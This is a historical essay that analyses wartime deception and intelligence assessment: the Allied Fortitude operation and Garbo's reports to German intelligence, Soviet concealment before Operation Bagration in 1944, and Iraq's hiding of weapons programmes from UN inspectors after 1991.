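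Masterman's account suggests that the agents did need radio support. Early in 1943 the British considered inventing seven to ten divisions, but Masterman's committee thought that agents could make them convincing only with supporting radio traffic. There were not enough people to produce it, and the false order of battle, the list of which units existed and where they stood, made real progress only when radio support became available the following winter. Masterman refused to rank the two channels, calling the question of which mattered more "idle and unprofitable". The low opinion of the dummies is easier to defend, since German aircraft had to see them and were making fewer flights.

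After D-Day, prisoners of war unintentionally helped the deception. The agents had reported many real divisions along with the fictitious ones. When the real divisions arrived in France, the Germans could question captured soldiers and confirm that Garbo and Brutus had been right about them. This made the Germans readier to believe in the divisions that were supposedly still in England. The deceivers did not control the prisoners, and many prisoners told the truth. But an uncontrolled source can protect against deception only if it can observe the false part of the story, and the prisoners could confirm only the true part.

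### How many divisions did FHW count?

The Germans recorded the false Allied order of battle in detail. The Allies later captured a German map in Italy, dated 15 May 1944, that included the imaginary formations, and Masterman says it drew largely on the double agents. They also found a German booklet for field commanders with coloured drawings of the badges of divisions that did not exist.

In the week of the landings, Garbo told the Germans that Britain had held 75 divisions before the invasion. The true number was about 50. Historians give different figures for FHW's own estimate at the end of May, mostly between 79 and 89.

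According to a popular story, FHW itself was to blame for this. Its officers supposedly began doubling their figures because Hitler's security service had been halving them before he saw them, and when the halving stopped, the doubled figures reached Hitler. Some writers have also suspected FHW's head, Alexis von Roenne, of misleading Hitler deliberately. The regime executed von Roenne in October 1944 after the failed plot to kill Hitler.

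The story is possible, but it isn't needed to explain most of the error. The extra formations on the German map were ones the British had invented and reported, whereas officers who wanted to double a total would have had to invent their own. Anyone who believed Garbo would have honestly arrived at 75 divisions. FHW's officers may have added more, or accepted doubtful reports too readily because a high figure suited them, but von Roenne's fate is not evidence that they did either.

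### How the deceivers knew what the Germans believed

Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted enemy signals, gave the Allies unusually good feedback. Garbo sent his reports by radio to the Abwehr in Madrid, whose staff enciphered them again on an Enigma machine and transmitted them to Berlin. British codebreakers could often read the second message, so the deceivers learned what Madrid had passed on, and sometimes what Berlin thought of it. Tavares calls this a "closed loop". Even before Garbo joined MI5, he had reported an invented convoy from Liverpool to Malta, and the British learned from decrypts that German submarines were preparing to intercept it.

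In the months before D-Day, the British used the same evidence to choose their agents. They hesitated over Brutus because they feared the Germans distrusted him, and approved him in January 1944 after secret sources indicated otherwise. They also studied how much the Abwehr paid each agent and what it asked him. The Germans asked no agent detailed questions about the Mulberries, the artificial harbours the Allies were going to tow to Normandy, so the planners could be fairly confident the secret was safe.

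The Allies continued to receive good news after the landings. On 9 June the Japanese military attaché in Berlin told Tokyo that he expected a landing around Calais and Dunkirk, because a separate army group was still on England's south-east coast. On 11 June Berlin told Madrid that the past week's reports from Garbo's network had proved correct "without exception".

Ultra did not reveal everything, however. The historian David Kenyon, whom Coldspur quotes, points out that the Abwehr could believe a report without the high command believing it or acting on it. Müller adds that German commanders settled some of their most important arguments in staff discussions, which never went out by radio. Guesses from other evidence could also be wrong. In 1943 a British general concluded from the absence of German reconnaissance aircraft that the Norwegian part of Operation Cockade, an earlier set of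 false invasion threats, had failed. But German records show that the high command was growing more nervous about Norway that year, mainly because of real raids.

The worst scare came in May 1944, when the Germans tricked an Abwehr officer in Lisbon, whom the British called Artist, into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany. Artist knew that Tricycle, one of the best double agents, was working for the British. The British had to stop using Tricycle, and they could not know how much Artist would reveal about the others. Masterman thought only the arrival of D-Day had saved the double-agent system.

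### The truth the Germans already had

The Germans also received accurate information. From the autumn of 1943 the British ambassador's valet in Turkey, whom they called Cicero, sold them photographs he had taken of the ambassador's secret papers. From these they learned the code name Overlord and could see that it stood for a major operation from Britain. The foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, suspected that the British had planted the papers. The papers were genuine but did not give the place or date, so even a reader who fully trusted them would have had to choose between Normandy and the Pas de Calais.

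The BBC gave a better clue to the date. It broadcast coded phrases to the French resistance every evening, and German intelligence had found out that two halves of a verse by Paul Verlaine would announce the invasion to one network. Monitors at the Fifteenth Army, which held the Pas de Calais, heard the second half on the evening of 5 June. The army went on alert for an attack there, but nobody alerted the Seventh Army in Normandy, where the Allies were about to land.

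Garbo sent the Germans a true warning. According to County Highway's *Operation Fortitude* (2024), he radioed Madrid in the early hours of 6 June, before the Germans had sighted the fleet, that the invasion had begun. The British wanted the warning to increase the Germans' trust in him, and they timed it to arrive too late to help the Germans much. It arrived even later than planned because his German handlers were not listening.

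The most accurate forecast came from Paul Fidrmuc, a businessman in Lisbon with the code name Ostro, who sold the Abwehr reports from agents in England whom he had invented. He had no connection with the British. Masterman's committee was afraid that he would guess the truth and considered several ways of getting rid of him, none of which worked. On 31 May he forecast the invasion correctly. Hesketh found no sign that he had relied on anything except his imagination.

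Ostro's forecast may have helped the deceivers. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, Hitler remarked on 6 June that one of the many reports the Germans had received had predicted the exact place, day and hour. He said this only confirmed his opinion that the real invasion had not come yet. He seems to have reasoned that such an accurate report must have been an enemy plant. Hitler knew that the Allies were trying to deceive him, and FHW had known it for months. Because he had no way to tell which reports the Allies controlled, this knowledge gave him a reason to reject a true one.

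### Garbo's message of 9 June

On 8 June the German high command stopped waiting and released its remaining armoured reserves for Normandy. At 10:30 that evening, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt's headquarters, which commanded German forces in the west, assigned the 1st SS Panzer Division and other units to the battle. The division, then in Belgium, began to move.

Garbo started transmitting at seven minutes past midnight and continued for just over two hours. He said that he had met three of his sub-agents in London, and listed the main formations, real and notional, in Sussex, Kent and East Anglia. None of these had taken part in the landings. He argued that if the Allies had 75 divisions and used 20 to 25 in Normandy, they would have some 50 left for a second attack, probably in the Pas de Calais. With the true total, they would have had only 25 to 30 left. Garbo asked Madrid to send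 his report to the high command urgently.

Madrid forwarded Garbo's message to Berlin, where intelligence staff condensed two hours of Morse code into a short paragraph. They kept his conclusion and his report of troops concentrated in the south-east, but dropped his full list of units. The paragraph reached Hitler's headquarters in Bavaria at 10:20 p.m. on 9 June, with a comment from Berlin that the report was credible. Colonel Friedrich-Adolf Krummacher, the intelligence liaison officer there, underlined the words about a diversion and wrote at the bottom that they confirmed "the view already held by us". General Alfred Jodl, the chief of operations, initialled the sheet. A pencilled note indicates that Hitler saw it too.

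At half past seven the next morning, Rundstedt's headquarters halted the 1st SS Panzer Division "as a consequence of certain information" and put the Fifteenth Army on alert. The 116th Panzer Division also turned towards the Pas de Calais. Hesketh and his brother Cuthbert, who worked with him, tried to identify this information and found three intelligence messages that had reached Krummacher in time.

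| Arrival on 9 June | Source | Content | Highest reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:35 | Coded phrases from London to a resistance network in Brussels | A landing within two days, with the fleet already on its way | Krummacher |
| 19:10 | "Josephine", through Stockholm | A second main attack expected in the Pas de Calais | Hitler |
| 22:20 | Garbo, through Madrid | Normandy a diversion, with the decisive attack probably in the Pas de Calais | Hitler |

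The Germans controlled the Brussels network. One of their intelligence stations commented that the Allies must know this, and that the message was therefore probably a deception. A more senior headquarters disagreed, but Krummacher did not think the message worth showing to Jodl. German officers were therefore able to ask who controlled a channel, and they had good reason to ask it about Garbo. Terry Crowdy, quoted by Coldspur, points out that British agents in occupied Europe had instructions to keep their transmissions under five minutes so that direction-finders could not locate them. Garbo had stayed on the air for 122 minutes. David Kahn, also quoted by Coldspur, writes that the apparent risk only impressed the Germans with the importance of his message.

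Josephine, who appeared to confirm Garbo's reports independently, was invented by Dr Kramer, a German in Stockholm whom the British did not control. Hesketh established that Kramer had access to Abwehr documents, and concluded that he had been reading the Fortitude story in them and sending it back with embellishments. This is circular reporting, in which one original claim arrives by several routes and readers count it as several confirmations. Within about three hours, Jodl saw reports from two apparent sources, one in Stockholm and one in London, that agreed about the Pas de Calais. Both probably originated in the same London office.

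### How much difference did Fortitude make?

The Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies* records that Michael Howard, the official historian of British strategic deception, thought Fortitude was perhaps the most complex and successful deception in the history of war. Hesketh believed that Garbo's message had caused the order of 10 June. But he knew that deceivers are tempted to claim too much, and he opened his history with Francis Bacon's version of the fable in which a fly sits on the axle of a chariot and admires the dust it thinks it is raising.

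His evidence for the message is good but not conclusive. In April 1946 Cuthbert Hesketh questioned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the high command, who was a prisoner at Nuremberg. At first Keitel could not remember the incident and suggested that air reconnaissance might have been the cause. When Hesketh showed him Garbo's message, he said it was "99% certain" that this was the cause. After he and Jodl later saw the other two messages, Keitel still chose Garbo's, while Jodl slightly preferred Josephine's. Both men were prisoners answering an officer from the unit that had sent the message, and Keitel may also have been an unreliable witness. He reportedly told the Allies that Hitler had sent two new divisions to Norway because of the diplomatic pressure on Sweden, but Müller found only one in the records, and it went to relieve a division that was leaving.

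A heading in the high command's war diary is better evidence, because its writer was not trying to please an interrogator. The appendix of important invasion documents for 10 June included an item called "News from Madrid", but no such item from Stockholm. The Madrid document itself has not survived.

Even so, the message confirmed what the Germans already thought, as Krummacher wrote. Masterman cites telephone records of a call on 9 June in which Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the armies on the Channel coast, told the Seventh Army that the supreme command expected a big landing further up the coast within days. The Germans stopped the tanks because they already feared this landing, though Garbo's report may have determined when they did so.

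The sceptics build on this point. Mary Kathryn Barbier, in *D-Day deception* (2009), argues that the Allies could have succeeded without the elaborate deception. As HistoryNet summarises her case, the Germans had expected the invasion in the Pas de Calais from the start, and Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the Fifteenth Army could not have reached Normandy in time anyway. The historian Craig Bickell also argues that the Germans positioned their forces mostly according to what they already believed.

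Müller objects that historians often find a German troop movement that suited the deceivers and assume that the deception caused it. His main example is the corpse with forged papers that the British used before the invasion of Sicily in 1943. German planners had already thought in 1942 that Sardinia was a likely target, and Hitler wondered aloud whether the British had planted the body. By the time of the landing, Germany had two divisions in Sicily and one in Sardinia. Germany did send troops to the Balkans, but Müller attributes this mainly to Hitler's fear that Italy would collapse or change sides, which would have put the region's oil, chrome and bauxite at risk. Müller makes a similar argument about Norway, where Hitler had been strengthening the defences since a British raid in March 1941.

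This is convincing for Norway, and it makes the usual account of Sicily look too simple. But Müller does not discuss Fortitude South, where the argument from existing beliefs works less well. The Germans certainly thought of the Pas de Calais for themselves, which may be enough to explain where they put their troops before 6 June. Their behaviour afterwards, when the Allies had landed somewhere else, is harder to explain. To keep expecting a second, larger landing, they had to believe that the Allies still had enough divisions for one, and they had learned about those divisions mainly from Brutus, Garbo and the radio traffic. Hesketh himself said that no message could have moved the Germans on 10 June if they had not already believed in FUSAG.

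Barbier's point about bombing cannot explain the halt either, because the 1st SS Panzer Division was already on the move when its orders changed. But broken bridges would have delayed the division, so its absence weakened the defence less than its strength on paper suggests. Masterman estimated that seven divisions that might have gone to the Cherbourg area stayed near the Pas de Calais for a fortnight after D-Day. Newspapers reported Jodl as saying that 15 had stayed, but he gave a second reason for keeping them there, to protect the launching sites for Germany's V-weapons. How many divisions would have left if FUSAG had never existed therefore cannot be known.

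The sceptics' arguments give no reason to think that German intelligence saw through FUSAG. Even after the real American Third Army went into action in Normandy under Patton at the beginning of August, the Germans did not conclude that the army group in England had been a hoax. On 25 October, more than four months after the landings, the Japanese military attaché in Stockholm reported to Tokyo that the Allies had broken up the army group.

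## Did German intelligence see through Soviet deception before Operation Bagration?

On 22 June 1944, sixteen days after the Normandy landings, the Red Army launched Operation Bagration against Army Group Centre, the German forces that held Belorussia. The offensive destroyed 28 of the 34 divisions in three German armies, according to the Hoover Institution (2019). All three armies had noticed preparations for an attack, the earliest more than three weeks beforehand, so the usual verdict that the Germans fell for the Soviet deception "hook, line, and sinker" (Hoover Institution, 2019) is too simple. But higher headquarters discounted the armies' warnings, and even the armies had not found most of the Soviet tanks.

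### How the Soviets hid the build-up

The Soviet term maskirovka means concealment, imitation and deception planned as one activity. Pirnie (1985), in *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II*, explains that a Soviet commander chose his maskirovka when he made his basic decision about an operation, before his staff wrote the detailed plan. Armstrong (1988), in *Soviet Operational Deception*, writes that the term is broader than the Western idea of deception because it also covers camouflage and the ordinary protection of secrets.

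*Analysis of Deep Attack Operations* (Connor, 1987) describes three plans for the summer that a Soviet commission compared in April 1944. The Red Army could continue south into the Balkans, but this would lead it away from Germany and leave strong German forces on its flank. It could drive north from Ukraine to the Baltic and trap every German unit north of the Pripyat Marshes, but the commission thought this was beyond the army's ability. The third plan, an attack on Belorussia, was less ambitious and more likely to work, and Stalin approved it by 12 April.

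*The Collapse of the Center*, a chapter in the U.S. Army's history of the war in the east, records that the Soviet build-up increased troop numbers in the four attacking fronts (army groups) by 60% and quadrupled their tanks and self-propelled guns. In the first three weeks of June alone, more than 75,000 railway wagons brought the fronts men and supplies.

On 29 May the Soviet high command ordered these fronts to bring up new troops only by night marches. By day, only small groups could move, and only in weather too bad for flying. Soldiers had to stay under camouflage and away from civilians, and new units had to keep radio silence. Their pilots could not fly reconnaissance over German territory. Anti-aircraft gunners were not to open massed fire on a lone German aircraft, presumably because a heavy barrage would have shown there was something to protect. In the sectors chosen for the assault,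 front-line troops dug fortifications and laid false minefields, as if preparing to defend.

Bilić (2020) gives more detail in *Bagration* but cites no sources. By his account, reinforcement trains ran mainly at night, while daytime traffic ran the other way to suggest that troops were leaving. Each army received only a hundred permits for daytime driving, and Soviet airmen flew over the forests looking for badly hidden units. The front commanders received their final directives on 31 May, but the army commanders below them did not get their orders until 20 June.

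The Soviets also added strength in a way that was hard to count, bringing in few new armies and mostly reinforcing units already at the front. A division that receives thousands of extra men without changing its name or position may look the same in the enemy's order of battle. Bilić says much of the new armour arrived as separate brigades and regiments, which were less conspicuous than a tank army. For the pursuit, the Soviets combined cavalry and tanks in improvised groups that did not appear in any official table of organisation.

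Similar methods had already worked in October 1943, when the 3rd Guards Tank Army secretly left a bridgehead south of Kiev and drove 200 kilometres to another north of the city. It left behind wrecked tanks and dummies, and its command posts kept up their routine radio traffic. The tank army had gone by 28 October, but Armstrong found that the German Eighth Army's map still showed it in the old bridgehead two days later. Another German army's map was four days behind on 3 November. However, Armstrong notes that poor radio security repeatedly gave Soviet deceptions away in this period.

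Whereas Fortitude fed the Germans a detailed false story, the Soviets mostly tried to leave German sources with nothing to report, which they could do without controlling any German agents. According to Pirnie, German intelligence in the east relied mainly on radio intercepts, aerial photographs and agents in territory that Germany had lost. Radio silence deprived the intercept stations of material. Night movement, camouflage and Soviet fighters kept reconnaissance aircraft from getting useful photographs, and the ban on contact with civilians made the agents' work harder.

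A lack of reports is evidence that the enemy isn't preparing an attack only if the source would probably have detected the preparations. Suppose German reconnaissance normally detects a large build-up 80% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. A month without a report is then five times as likely on a quiet front as on one where the enemy is preparing to attack. If concealment cuts the chance of detection to 20%, this likelihood ratio falls to 1.25, and the lack of reports is almost no evidence of a quiet front. But an analyst who doesn't know how good the concealment is will keep treating it as strong evidence.

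Sudden radio silence can also warn of an attack. Soviet radios on the Finnish front stopped transmitting a few days before the offensive there opened on 10 June, and the Finns had learned that this meant an attack was likely. On 1 June, Finnish army intelligence had already forecast the offensive, but the army's operations chief did not believe the forecast.

### What they displayed elsewhere

On 3 May the Soviet General Staff ordered two false build-ups for 5 to 15 June. In the south, the 3rd Ukrainian Front was to simulate eight or nine divisions near the Moldavian border. In the north, the 3rd Baltic Front was to simulate a concentration south of Pskov, which would threaten Riga. According to Pirnie, the southern order required real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols to defend the dummy tanks, and the front had to photograph its own display from the air to check that it was convincing.

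The Soviets also hid the 5th Guards Tank Army's move from the Romanian sector to Belorussia. The front it was leaving built five false concentration areas for tanks and twelve for artillery, along with fake fuel and ammunition dumps. Soldiers made tank tracks on the ground and played recordings of engines through loudspeakers. The tank army's staff left a script of radio messages for others to send, including some in deliberately weak code.

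German agents outside Soviet control reported some of these mock-ups, exposing part of the display. This did not help the Germans much, because they still did not know where the real tanks had gone. On 22 June they had not yet identified the 5th Guards Tank Army in Belorussia. Bilić says they thought it was still in Romania.

The most convincing threat was a real force of three tank armies opposite Lvov, in western Ukraine, which were due to attack after the offensive in Belorussia had begun. Connor says the Germans regarded the location of tank armies as one of the best signs of where the next offensive would come. Anyone who correctly located these armies from photographs or radio intercepts would probably still have drawn the wrong conclusion about which attack would come first.

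The Soviets had less feedback on their deceptions than the British had on theirs. Pirnie found no evidence that the Soviets had a source comparable to Ultra. They checked their deceptions through their own reconnaissance, the results of operations and the questioning of captured German officers. Partisans behind the German lines also helped, as Bacon (1998) notes in *Second World War Deception*, and the British passed on some information from Ultra.

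### What each German headquarters knew

In the first week of May, Foreign Armies East (FHO), the German army staff branch that assessed the Soviet Union, considered two possible offensives, one from western Ukraine past Warsaw to the Baltic and the other into the Balkans. These were the two plans the Soviet commission had rejected. FHO thought the Baltic plan would demand more skill than the Red Army had, so it expected the main attack in the south. It predicted that the front north of the Pripyat Marshes would stay quiet. FHO's head, Reinhard Gehlen, told Army Group Centre to expect a "calm summer".

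Heavy railway traffic in western Ukraine led FHO to revise this forecast on 12 May. It still expected the main attack towards the Balkans, but now forecast another large one towards Lvov, Lublin and Brest. Army Group Centre had been reinforcing its southernmost corps, the LVI Panzer Corps, to meet such an attack. Field Marshal Walter Model, who commanded the neighbouring Army Group North Ukraine, wanted the corps for an attack of his own, and Hitler gave it to him on 20 May. The transfer shortened Army Group Centre's front by only 6%, but took away 15% of its divisions, 88% of its tanks, half its tank destroyers and a third of its heavy artillery.

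Soviet concealment worked until 30 May, when the German Ninth Army reported a build-up north of Rogachev. The Third Panzer Army soon recognised preparations south-east of Vitebsk, and the Fourth Army predicted attacks on its own front. The Ninth Army also found a more dangerous concentration west of the Berezina. Pirnie judges that the armies correctly anticipated most of the places where the Soviets would attack, and roughly when.

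FHO dismissed this activity in early June as "apparently a deception". Field Marshal Ernst Busch, who commanded Army Group Centre, hardly reacted to the reports. He was more worried about his southern flank and getting his panzer corps back. The Germans had also learned in late May that two new Soviet fronts had replaced the old one opposite them. *The Collapse of the Center* says this reorganisation should have alerted them but did not.

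By 14 June FHO was no longer predicting a quiet front. At a conference of chiefs of staff, Gehlen warned that the Soviets might strike Army Group Centre and Army Group South Ukraine, which held the Romanian sector, as preliminaries to a bigger offensive against Army Group North Ukraine. But General Kurt Zeitzler, the chief of the army general staff, had announced beforehand that the meeting "would not particularly concern Army Group Center".

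More warnings arrived over the following week. Agents had picked up rumours that Marshal Georgy Zhukov, Stalin's deputy supreme commander, was in charge opposite Army Group Centre, and a captured Soviet pilot confirmed them. Prisoners said that their political instructors were stressing the recovery of all Soviet territory as the first objective, and Belorussia was the largest part still in German hands. On the night of 19 June, partisans laid more than 5,000 mines on roads and railways behind the German lines. These reports came by different routes and fitted together, which is close to what all-source fusion is supposed to provide, and there is no sign that the Soviets had planted any of them. Zhukov's presence in particular suggested something larger than a diversion.

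Army Group Centre's headquarters treated the reports as routine. In its war diary for 20 June, it noted only that the partisans' activity meant an early offensive "cannot be ruled out". Busch flew to Germany that afternoon to see Hitler about administrative matters and was still there when the attack began.

General Hans Jordan, who commanded the Ninth Army, wrote in its war diary on 22 June that the army had repeatedly told the army group it expected "this year's main Soviet offensive". The army group had answered by citing orders from the high command, and Jordan thought it had lacked the courage to pass his views upwards. He may have been protecting his reputation, since the attack had already begun farther north, and a general can easily believe that the main blow will fall on his own army. But he wrote the entry two days before the Soviets attacked the Ninth Army, and the army's report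 of 30 May shows that it was already concerned then.

The correct warnings therefore failed at two levels. Busch saw his job as carrying out Hitler's order to hold the line, and he did not press his armies' case. FHO, which compared reports from the whole Eastern Front, had forecast that the main offensive would come in Ukraine, and it explained the new reports that contradicted this as a Soviet trick. It had good reason to expect tricks, but it was much more suspicious of the evidence for the real build-up than of its own forecast.

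### What the armies missed

The armies at the front were right about the attack but badly underestimated the forces behind it. The table compares what they had found with what was there. The figures for tank corps and tanks are less certain than the rest because the German figures for both come from Bilić.

| Soviet forces for the offensive | German picture on 22 June | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
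| 6th Guards Army and 28th Army | Not identified | At the front, ready to attack |
| 5th Guards Tank Army | Placed in Romania | In reserve in Belorussia |
| 2nd Guards Army and 51st Army | Placed in the Crimea | Assigned to the Belorussian fronts |
| Tank corps | 3 identified | 10 |
| Tanks and assault guns | 400 to 1,100 | 4,000 to 5,000 |

The history website Globe at War reports a German undercount of similar size, about 4,000 tanks and assault guns. This undercount helps explain the high command's reaction, because a few hundred tanks could support the kind of limited attack that Gehlen described on 14 June. Bilić suggests that the Germans expected their fortified positions to hold out against such an attack until reserves arrived.

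FHO may have been closer to the truth about the Red Army as a whole. The German historian Hans-Heinrich Wilhelm compared its figures with other records in Wilhelm and de Jong (1974), *Zwei Legenden aus dem Dritten Reich* ("Two Legends from the Third Reich"). FHO estimated that the Soviets had about 12,500 tanks and assault guns on average during 1944, and its totals for tanks roughly match those in the official Soviet history. It compiled at least some of these figures after Bagration. If it had similar figures in June, it knew that thousands of tanks existed and had to decide where they were. Each tank it failed to find in Belorussia would then have made the threat in Ukraine look bigger.

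Wilhelm found that FHO itself had promoted the legend in his title, that its sober experts warned Hitler correctly and he ignored them. Late in the war the branch compiled its old forecasts, mainly to justify itself to historians, and Gehlen confirmed in 1972 that he had commissioned several papers for that purpose. Wilhelm concluded from the records that Hitler usually agreed with his experts, often without knowing it. Hitler certainly had no correct FHO forecast of Bagration to ignore, since the officers who were right served in the armies at the front.

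### Did the Soviets control the Max reports?

FHO had one source that seemed to have information from inside the Soviet command. Richard Kauder, an Austrian of Jewish birth who used the name Klatt, ran a network from Sofia for the Abwehr. Wikipedia's *Klatt Bureau (spy network)* says the network sent about 10,700 cables on the Soviet armed forces between 1942 and 1944. The Germans called these the Max reports. Kauder got them from Ira Longin, a Russian émigré.

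The British read some of the cables through Ultra and warned Stalin that he might have a traitor in his high command, but the cables continued. They may have continued because the Soviets were sending them on purpose, or because there was no traitor to find.

After the war, British investigators became fairly sure that Longin was a Soviet agent and that Moscow had supplied the Max reports as deception. Kauder admitted that he had suspected as early as 1941 that the Soviets were using him, but had asked no questions because he was safe as long as the Abwehr was satisfied. He also said that near the end of the war a member of the network had told him of working for the Soviets since 1939.

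Some of the other evidence is much weaker. In August 1946 the American Strategic Services Unit (1946) in London cabled that Kauder had been a Russian double agent. It had heard this from MI5, which had heard it from MI6, whose men in Istanbul had heard it from a French officer. A single claim could therefore appear in the files of four services.

Some evidence also counts against Soviet control. The Soviets investigated Kauder's loyalties, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had been running him. According to *Richard Kauder*, another encyclopedia article, Soviet-controlled agents in American uniforms later tried to kidnap him from American custody. They may have wanted to silence him, but they may also have wanted to find out where his reports came from. Some historians now think Longin invented most of the reports.

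If the Soviets wrote the Max reports, they had something like the British double agents, and the contrast with Fortitude is less sharp. If Longin made them up, Max was more like Ostro, the freelance in Lisbon, and Longin would have had good reason to tell the Germans what they found plausible. Either way, the reports could have strengthened FHO's expectations without giving it independent evidence. But neither Pirnie nor *The Collapse of the Center* traces the forecasts of May and June 1944 to Max, and FHO had enough other reasons to expect an attack in the south.

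### Was it reasonable to expect an attack in the south?

FHO's defenders can point out that its early May forecast followed from good evidence. As Connor explains, all five Soviet tank armies had fought in Ukraine over the winter and were still there in April. About four-fifths of the Red Army's mobile divisions were also south of the Pripyat Marshes. Army Group Centre had held its line through the winter, the swamps and forests in its sector hindered large tank forces, and the Soviets did not yet have the numerical advantage there that they usually wanted before attacking.

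The offensive in Ukraine was also real. On 13 July the 1st Ukrainian Front attacked towards Lvov with about a million men, and the three tank armies the Germans had been watching took part. An attack on Romania followed in August. In May, FHO had therefore correctly identified two offensives, but it was wrong about their order and wrong to expect the front in Belorussia to stay quiet.

This is a fair defence of the early May forecast, when most of the reinforcements had not yet reached Belorussia, but it is much less convincing for June. The forecast depended on where the Soviet forces had been in April, and from 30 May the armies were reporting that this had changed. In terms of Magruder's principle, the deceivers only had to avoid disturbing a belief the Germans had reached on their own. Bacon adds that earlier Soviet offensives in the south had conditioned the Germans to expect another.

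The defenders have a better argument about decisions. Germany did not have enough armour for the whole front. On the eve of the attack, Army Group Centre had three panzer or panzer grenadier (motorised infantry) divisions for 488 miles, while the two army groups in Ukraine and Romania had 18. Seeing through the deception would not have removed the threat from the Soviet tank armies near Lvov, which would have faced a weaker defence if Hitler had sent many of those divisions north. Pirnie compares the Soviets to chess players who use threats to pin down their opponent.

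Better intelligence might not have saved Army Group Centre. Jordan believed his army could stop the offensive only if Hitler let it give ground, and blamed the orders for rigid defence more than any lack of warning. Veal's *The collapse of the German army in the East* (1991) lists intelligence failures as only one of seven causes of that summer's defeats. The others include German defensive doctrine, Soviet numbers and the loss of air superiority.

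### Deception and self-deception

The dates help to separate the effects of Soviet deception from the Germans' own mistakes. In the first week of May, FHO concluded that the Soviet offensive would come in the south. The Soviet General Staff had only just ordered the false build-ups, which were not due to start until 5 June. The build-ups therefore cannot have caused FHO's original forecast or Hitler's transfer of the LVI Panzer Corps on 20 May.

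There is also little evidence that the displays had any effect once they began. The southern one should have drawn attention to Romania, but by the conference of 14 June, near the end of the planned display, the German high command had become less worried about the Balkans and more worried about western Ukraine, where the threat was real. The northern display does not seem to have changed FHO's forecasts. It may have helped to keep some units in place, but there is little sign that the dummies misled the high command.

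Historians disagree about why the panzer corps was moved. Pirnie writes that false intelligence deluded Hitler into moving it. *The Collapse of the Center* describes a quarrel over resources. Model asked for the corps on 15 May, and over the next few days reports from his own headquarters led the Germans to conclude that the coming offensive would miss Army Group Centre. Busch gave up the corps without protest, although one of his army commanders had warned him what Model was doing. The real Soviet armies opposite Model made his case plausible, but the Soviets could hardly have planned for a German general trying to take tanks from a neighbouring army group. The chapter concludes that the Germans also deluded themselves, almost hypnotically, into expecting the main attack in Ukraine because they were ready for it there.

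Soviet concealment, by contrast, clearly had an effect. It hid the build-up for about a month and the 5th Guards Tank Army until the attack. North-west of Vitebsk, the 6th Guards Army completely surprised the Third Panzer Army, even though the panzer army had been expecting trouble on the other side of the city. If the Germans had counted 4,000 tanks, FHO would have found it much harder to call the build-up a deception.

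Much of what is known about the Soviet orders comes from accounts that the Soviets published from the 1970s onwards, when their army was teaching maskirovka to its officers and had reason to present it as a success. These accounts are good evidence of what commanders ordered, but not of how well the troops obeyed or how the Germans interpreted what they saw. The German forecasts and war diaries are better evidence of what the Germans believed at the time. They support the Soviet claim to have hidden whole armies, but give much less support to the idea that an elaborate false picture fooled the Germans.

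The high command also continued to expect a bigger attack in Ukraine after the offensive began. On 23 June the Soviets closed in behind Vitebsk, and Busch reported that he could not close the gap without giving up the city or receiving new units. The high command would not take divisions from Army Group North Ukraine. It did not realise until 28 June that the Soviets were heading for Minsk, far behind the German front. By then Soviet forces had surrounded two corps, some 70,000 men, at Bobruysk.

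## How much did Iraq manage to hide from UN inspectors between 1991 and 1998?

For four years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid an entire biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors who had the right to go anywhere in the country. It also hid how far its chemical, missile and nuclear work had gone. Much of this came out by the end of 1995, and the inspectors eventually accounted for all but two of the long-range missiles Iraq had imported. Unlike the German staffs of 1944, who had to judge their enemies from a distance, the inspectors could enter buildings, take samples and question the people who worked there.

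### What the inspectors could do

The Security Council set the terms of the cease-fire in Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, any missile with a range over 150 kilometres, and the means of making them. It had 15 days to declare what it held and where. Inspectors would then check the declaration and supervise the destruction. The resolution also gave Iraq a reason to comply, because the ban on its oil exports would end only when the Council decided that Iraq had disarmed (Ekéus, *Iraq Disarmed*, 2023).

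The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), first headed by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, to deal with Iraq's missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, handled the nuclear work. In May 1991, under heavy pressure, Iraq accepted rules that Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, describes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* as the most intrusive any international inspectors had ever had. The teams could arrive without notice, remove documents, interview staff, collect samples and install cameras. The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude photography aircraft, and a few governments shared satellite pictures and defectors' reports.

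### What outsiders had missed before the war

For years, the IAEA had made twice-yearly visits to the facilities that Iraq declared at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA (1992), and the agency had no hard information about the rest. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, or raise the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. FAS's *Deception Activities*, a compilation drawn largely from UNSCOM's reports, estimates that the secret nuclear programme had more than 20,000 staff and cost $7 billion to $10 billion. According to a former inspector's history on exportcontrols.info, Iraq expected to have large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

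Satellite photographs did not reveal the programme either. One of Iraq's methods used calutrons, giant electromagnets that separate isotopes by weight. The technique dated from the 1940s, and few American photo-interpreters knew what it looked like. The main plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence because it stood inside a larger military zone, and no visible power supply because its electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. Iraqi officials knew what American satellites could see, because the United States had shared its pictures with them during their war with Iran. They also bought the magnets from a European foundry as rough castings and finished them in Iraq, so the order looked harmless. Iraq had left each foreign source with little to report, as the Red Army had before Bagration.

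### One plan for every channel

After the war, Iraq could no longer simply keep quiet, because the resolution obliged it to declare its weapons. According to UNSCOM's final report, published with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), a high-level committee in Baghdad decided in the spring of 1991 to hand over part of the arsenal, mainly the least modern weapons, and keep the rest. Iraq would also deny having any biological weapons programme. FAS gives UNSCOM's later figures for what Iraq declared and what it kept back.

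| Weapons | Declared to UNSCOM | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational long-range missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Chemical and biological warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | All |

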